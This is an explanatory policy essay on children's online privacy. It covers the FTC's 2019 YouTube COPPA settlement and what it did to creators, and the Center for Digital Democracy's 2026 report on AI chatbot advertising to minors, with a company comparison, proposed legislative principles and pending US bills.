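Golin blamed parents' worries about inappropriate recommendations and excessive screen time on a business model of using data to maximize watch time. The order does not address that model. Its rules for Google cover labels, staff training, parental notice and consent, and the use of old data. It also repeats COPPA's exception for internal operations, which is loosely worded and allows companies to "personalize the content." The order leaves open whether a company may tailor recommendations to a child's viewing history, which seems hard to do without building the kind of profile that the exception forbids.

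Chopra argued that Google would keep benefiting from the data it had collected unlawfully. YouTube trains its recommendation algorithm on viewing records to predict which video will keep a viewer watching, and more records generally improve those predictions. Years of children's viewing data would therefore have improved YouTube's recommendations for children, while a competitor that obeyed COPPA would have had less data to train on. This is why the groups had asked Google to destroy inferences as well as raw data, although even that might not have undone what the algorithm had already learned.

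Simons and Wilson answered that COPPA allows companies to analyze how people use children's content, and that treating better recommendations as an illegal gain was "highly speculative." They had a point that the gain would be hard to value. But COPPA's exception for internal operations applies only if a company uses the information for nothing else, and the FTC alleged in its own complaint that Google used the same kind of identifiers for behavioral advertising.

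YouTube again did more than the order required. It rebuilt search and recommendations for children's videos to exclude personal data, according to Johnson and colleagues, and turned off notifications, playlists and home-page autoplay for those videos. Excluding personal data dealt with one of Slaughter's concerns, that a child using a parent's device might get videos chosen from the parent's history. YouTube could still recommend one children's video after another, and an algorithm can be designed to keep a child watching without any record of that child. The safeguards also depend on videos being correctly labeled as made for kids. The FTC said that Disney's mislabeled videos exposed children to unrestricted comments and to autoplay of videos not made for kids.

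The groups' demand for a platform with no recommendations or autoplay would have directly addressed watch time, but it went well beyond COPPA, which governs data collection. Courts can order a company to do more than the law requires if the remedy is reasonably related to the violation. That connection would have been easier to show for a check on false labels than for a ban on recommendations.

### What did the changes cost?

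Creators called the coming changes the "COPPAcalypse." Some tried turning off personalized ads before the deadline and saw their ad prices fall by 60 to 90 percent. Online petitions against the new rules drew more than a million signatures. CCFC answered in Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that the groups had asked the FTC to investigate Google, not individual creators, and had opposed shifting the burden to creators. Commissioner Phillips (2019), who voted for the settlement, also warned in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* that children might see "less and lower quality content," but he thought COPPA justified this.

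Johnson and colleagues tested that prediction using 5,066 popular American channels and the 1.8 million videos those channels released between July 2018 and December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of the channels had released only children's videos, 597 had released a mixture, and 3,772 had released none. The researchers compared how much each group's output changed after January 2020. They used the channels with no children's videos as a control so that they would not mistake the effects of events that affected all of YouTube, such as the pandemic, for effects of the settlement.

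The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels released 18 percent fewer videos than they otherwise would have. The share of original material fell by 9 percent, as creators reused more old footage, and the share of videos with manual captions fell by 28 percent. Views fell by 20 percent. The 2024 version also reports that 17.5 percent of children's channels released nothing in 2020, compared with about 5 percent of the control group. Smaller channels lost the most, while the largest quarter of channels saw no significant change in views.

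Phillips's warning largely proved correct, although the study can't show how much of the decline came from the order. YouTube removed personalized ads and many viewer features at the same time, so the study could not separate their effects. It also notes that YouTube may have restricted personalization more than COPPA required. Some advertisers may have moved their money to the control channels, which would exaggerate the effect. The sample included only channels that were still popular in June 2021, so it probably missed some of the worst-hit creators, which would understate the effect.

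A 20 percent fall in views hurts creators, but parents worried about screen time might welcome it. The loss of original and captioned videos is harder to defend, because captions help deaf children follow a video and can help others learn to read. The groups' own plan would probably have reduced creators' income further by taking their videos off the main site and ending recommendations. The groups had proposed the $100 million fund partly to encourage better videos, but Google set up its version without their conditions.

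## What do Chester and CDD now want done about AI-driven marketing to children?

Chester and CDD now want lawmakers to restrict what AI systems may do to children, as well as what data companies may collect about them. They came to this position gradually. In May 2019, before the YouTube settlement was announced, CDD and CCFC filed another COPPA complaint over Amazon's Echo Dot Kids Edition, a smart speaker for children. They accused Amazon of keeping recordings of children's voices even after parents tried to delete them. The FTC and the Justice Department later made similar allegations about Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, and Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 to settle them, as Kopp (2026) notes in *The Persuasion Pipeline*. Like the YouTube case, the Amazon case concerned records that a company held about children.

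In his 2025 interview on The Leading Voices in Food, Chester said AI would let food companies and their advertising agencies create a personalized ad in minutes, "if not eventually milliseconds," and even tailor products and packaging to individuals. He described food companies pooling data with supermarkets, social media platforms and streaming services. When companies say they don't know exactly who a child is, he said, "they know where they are and how to reach them." He gave no measurements of how these methods affect children. He wanted public health advocates to push for rules on generative AI in marketing to young people, and suggested borrowing from the UK's design code for children's services and the EU's Digital Services Act.

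On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalize ads and other content. CDD, EPIC and 34 other organizations asked the FTC to step in. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) argued that people tell chatbots things about their health, relationships and beliefs that ordinary browsing would not reveal. The organizations also said that a 2020 FTC order required Meta to assess the risks of any new use of data, and that using private conversations this way without clear disclosure and opt-in consent appeared to be unfair and deceptive.

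The groups wanted the FTC to suspend the plan, investigate it and publish the findings. They also asked the agency to finish a stalled 2023 proposal that would stop Meta from making money from minors' data, with an exception for limited security purposes. Meta went ahead on schedule and gave American users no way to opt out. According to Kopp, Meta excludes conversations about religion, politics, health and sexual orientation from ad targeting. That meets part of the groups' objection if its filters work.

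### One question, six layers

CDD released *The Persuasion Pipeline* on August 13, 2026, although the report is dated June. Kopp wrote it, Chester advised on strategy and supplied references, and Montgomery reviewed the text. Anthropic is one of the companies Kopp assesses, and she disclosed that she used its Claude model to find sources and draft passages. She said she had read every cited source herself.

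Kopp divides AI-driven marketing into six layers. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot which foundation will cover her acne for a school dance on Friday. In the first layer, data collection, the company learns from this one question that she is worried about her acne, wants to buy makeup and needs it by Friday. It may link this information to her account or her earlier chats. In the second layer, profiling, software compares her with millions of other users and puts her in a cohort, a group of people predicted to behave alike, such as those about to buy makeup. The company may store that label or discard it after one use.

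The next layer is targeting. A cosmetics brand might tell the advertising system only that it wants sales, and the system looks for the people most likely to buy. If teenagers respond best, it will show them the ad even though nobody chose to target them. In the fourth layer, creative generation, AI writes the ad, perhaps in her age group's slang. The fifth is interaction, in which the product comes up in conversation. She can ask whether it suits oily skin, and the system can adjust its pitch to her answers. Finally, in measurement, the system checks whether she clicked or bought and uses the result to improve the next attempt on her or someone like her.

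Some of this resembles an AI adviser that the cosmetics company Fenty Beauty launched in WhatsApp in April 2026. Fenty wanted it to feel "like a text from a friend." A user describes her skin, and the adviser suggests products alongside videos and fan reviews, then links to Fenty's store.

In *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy's press release for the report, Chester said that a teenager using one of these systems faces a model "optimizing against her as she types" and that every exchange teaches it "how to sell to the next child a little more effectively." He added, "It is the business model these companies chose." His claim about every exchange overstates what current products do. Microsoft, for example, does not train its models on conversations from minors' accounts, according to Kopp.

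### What are the companies doing?

The report's most prominent finding is that seven of nine companies are "confirmed or likely" to put advertising in AI chats, use chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Kopp rated her certainty about each practice. A high rating means the company or strong public documentation confirms the practice. A medium rating means there is strong indirect evidence but no direct confirmation. The practices she calls "likely" generally have a medium rating.

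| Company | Advertising and AI chat, June 2026 | Stated limits for minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions, chosen partly from past chats | No ads during the test for users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be |
| Microsoft | Ads in Copilot | No personalized ads on minors' accounts, but other ads may appear |
| Amazon | Sponsored products in Alexa for Shopping | No interest-based ads on child profiles |
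| Meta | No ads inside chats, but chats help target ads elsewhere | Ads for users it identifies as minors use only age and location |
| Google | Ads in its AI Mode search, none in the Gemini app | None specific to AI advertising |
| Snap | Brands' AI agents in the Chat tab; "likely" use of My AI chats for ads | None specific to AI advertising |
| xAI | Ads around Grok on X; "likely" use of chats for ads | None specific to AI advertising |
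| Anthropic | No ads, by public pledge | Restricted to adults |
| TikTok | No standalone chatbot | In the US, advertisers can target minors only by broad traits such as location and language |

The evidence is solid for the first four companies and more mixed for the next three. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and Kopp rated the use of those chats for ads "unclear / likely." For xAI, she relied on Grok's integration with X, which uses its data broadly for advertising.

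The count covers advertising to users in general, so it does not show that seven companies target minors through chatbots. OpenAI and Meta say they exclude minors from the practices that put them on the list. OpenAI predicts a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. It admits that the system makes mistakes, and no outsider has audited it. OpenAI's promise to exclude minors also covers only the testing phase. Meta's limits don't apply to a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult unless Meta works out her real age. In May 2026 Meta announced technology meant to do that.

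Nobody has published a count of how many minors these gaps affect. The clearest documented examples of exposure are more ordinary: Microsoft acknowledges that ads may appear in Copilot on minors' accounts, and Snap runs AI advertising agents in an app with a very young audience. Snap's agents look like any other contact except for a light-gray "Ad" label.

### Does the advertising work on children?

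Children under about eight generally can't recognize that an ad is trying to persuade them, and a more critical understanding develops at around 10 to 12, according to research Kopp cites. Those findings come from conventional advertising. A sales pitch inside a friendly conversation would probably be harder to recognize, but this needs testing.

The performance figures in the report come mostly from the advertising business. Microsoft reported that ads in Copilot had a 73 percent higher click-through rate than ads in traditional search. Criteo, an advertising technology company, said that people arriving at stores from ChatGPT were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as those from other referral channels. Neither figure is specific to minors. People who ask a chatbot for a product may already be closer to buying, so the difference could come from who is asking rather than better persuasion.

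Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested recognition more directly in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). They had 179 adults use chatbots with no ads, labeled ads or unlabeled ads woven into the answers. Participants struggled to spot the ads and considered them manipulative once they knew about them. The findings support CDD's concern about disguised advertising, but they don't show how a 12-year-old would react or what she would buy.

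Some of Kopp's strongest claims are interpretations of how the software works. She argues that when Meta's or Google's advertising systems select the people most likely to respond, they are in effect assessing susceptibility. That fairly describes what the systems do, but predicting that someone will click on a makeup ad is different from detecting that she feels insecure and exploiting it. Kopp also warns that AI will worsen racial disparities in food marketing. Those disparities are well documented. In 2017, Black teenagers saw 119 percent more food-related ads than their White peers. But that figure predates today's generative AI, so it doesn't show that AI makes the disparities worse.

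Kopp replies, in effect, that outsiders can't get better evidence because the companies disclose almost nothing about these capabilities. This is a good argument for audits and disclosure, but weaker support for assuming that companies already use every capability on minors.

### Can a company steer a child without keeping a record?

The report's central legal argument is that privacy law mostly governs information about an identifiable person, while AI can influence someone without such information. A model learns from millions of people that users who ask certain questions tend to buy certain products. When a new user asks a similar question, the system can place her in that group, choose an ad and discard the classification within seconds. She has no profile to inspect or delete. Collecting less data about her would not help much, because the model bases its predictions on other people's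 data.

Kopp points to real-time bidding as a working example. When a page loads, an automated auction sends out a request containing signals about the user. Advertisers' software compares the signals with learned patterns and bids for the space, and the request may then disappear. California has some of the strongest US rules on inferences, but its rights over automated decisions apply only to "significant" decisions, and the state's regulations exclude advertising from that category.

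The argument is sound, but it does not fit the report's best-documented examples. Meta targets ads using people's conversations, and ChatGPT draws on past chats and stored memories. Both practices depend on personal data, so a strong privacy law could restrict them. For anyone aged 13 or over, the gap in federal law is simpler because COPPA does not apply.

The problem is clearer with contextual advertising, which COPPA permits. A chatbot can match these ads to a child's own question rather than to a video, as on YouTube. If a child asked about a private worry such as acne, an ad for acne cream would arguably still be contextual. OpenAI already bases ads on the current conversation for users in the UK and the EU who refuse personalized ads. Kopp notes that the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would exempt ads based on a user's latest prompt from its limits on targeted advertising.

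### The four principles

Kopp proposes four principles for legislation, which she addressed to California but wrote so that Congress and other states could use them.

The first proposal is to make commercial influence "legible." Companies would have to disclose what their systems are built to maximize, such as purchases or time spent, and label paid influence in ways young people can recognize. The disclosures would mainly serve regulators and researchers, because Kopp does not expect children to act on them. This proposal is the easiest of the four to defend because it would produce some of the missing evidence.

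The second would ban certain practices. At a minimum, Kopp wants to prohibit ads targeted or personalized to children, and she would prefer to ban all advertising to them. She would also stop companies from inferring minors' emotions for commercial purposes, optimizing for how persuadable minors are, or feeding the measured results of marketing to minors back into the system. The last ban would affect far more than manipulative chatbots, since advertisers routinely use sales results to improve their campaigns.

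The third principle would replace tests such as COPPA's "actual knowledge" with one based on effects. If a system's output reached minors in disproportionate numbers, the company would have to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent the banned practices. Companies would no longer benefit from not knowing which users are children. Kopp says the new test would also avoid the debate over age verification, but that seems too optimistic, because a company can't measure how many minors it reaches without some estimate of its users' ages. Surveys or samples might be enough, and would be less intrusive than checking everyone, but the law would have to specify that they are sufficient.

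The fourth would put responsibility on the companies. They could not use outside targeting data in a minor's chatbot conversations, or use those conversations to build advertising profiles, even with a parent's consent. They would also have to accept independent audits of commercial influence on their models, similar to the audit CDD demanded of Google in 2019. Treating parental consent as insufficient is a notable change for an organization whose founders campaigned for COPPA, which relies on that consent. Kopp argues that neither a parent nor a child can judge a system whose workings they can't see.

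Opponents of regulation are often objecting to proposals other than CDD's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has long opposed mandatory age checks because they force adults as well as children to identify themselves. CDD's plan would not require such checks or bar minors from chatbots, so this objection applies only if companies respond to the effects test by verifying everyone's age. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has defended targeted advertising as a way to pay for free online services. That argument does apply to CDD's plan, and the fall in children's videos after the YouTube settlement gives it some support. A ban on all advertising to children would remove the contextual ads that YouTube's creators could still rely on.

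The First Amendment is another obstacle. Kopp acknowledges that a full advertising ban is the part most open to challenge. In a 2001 case over one state's restrictions on tobacco ads close to schools, the Supreme Court threw the restrictions out, ruling that they kept too much truthful speech from adults. She is more confident about rules on product design, citing a 2025 ruling in which a federal appeals court let California restrict addictive feeds for minors on the reasoning that the state was regulating product design, not speech. A ban on using children's emotional states to sell to them might survive on similar grounds, but the 2025 ruling did not concern advertising.

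### How much of this is law?

The FTC has partly addressed CDD's concerns about data. Its amended COPPA rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply. They now need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal information to third parties for targeted advertising. In a statement in CDD's *Digital Youth*, Kopp also welcomed stricter limits on how long companies keep data and called the rule "a small but significant step."

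COPPA 2.0, a bill from Markey and Senator Bill Cassidy, would extend privacy protections to teenagers and ban targeted advertising to the minors it covers. When the Senate passed it, CDD welcomed the vote and praised the bill for letting states enact stronger laws. The House instead passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on June 29, 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026) called it landmark legislation. Members had agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

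The House passed the package 267-117 but left out a "duty of care" that senators considered essential, which would legally oblige platforms to guard against certain harms (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). That left the bill facing a competing Senate measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start again.

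Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act comes closer to CDD's position because it would bar advertising to minors inside chatbots. But Kopp objects that it applies only when the law treats a company as knowing that a user is a minor. She makes the same criticism of Maryland's law, which already restricts targeted advertising to minors. She found that more than three dozen states had adopted over 100 AI laws by early 2026, but that none of those laws was aimed at AI-driven marketing as a whole.

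CDD thinks the FTC has moved in the wrong direction on age verification. In a policy statement on February 25, 2026, the agency let general-audience and mixed-audience services collect personal information without parental consent in order to determine which users are children. CDD, EPIC and Fairplay responded in March that the policy set weaker standards for security, outside oversight and deletion than the FTC's own rules and guidance, and asked the agency to revise it and write formal rules. Kopp said that most major platforms already know which users are children and avoid acting on that knowledge because of the obligations that follow.

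Kopp returned to this problem in August, when Meta settled lawsuits by state attorneys general over harm to young users. According to the Center for Digital Democracy, Meta will pay roughly $17 billion over ten years, about a hundred times what Google paid over YouTube. Meta also agreed to shut Instagram down overnight on minors' accounts, cap their daily use, stop notifications during school hours and remove "like" counts. Kopp welcomed these changes but said the settlement did not change Meta's advertising business, and that each year's payment equaled about ten days of Meta's profit. Much of the protection depends on Meta correctly identifying minors, so she wants independent experts to examine the systems it uses to identify them. Still, several of the changes directly limit how long children spend on Instagram. CDD sought to limit children's time on YouTube in 2019 by asking for children's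 videos without recommendations or autoplay, but it did not succeed.
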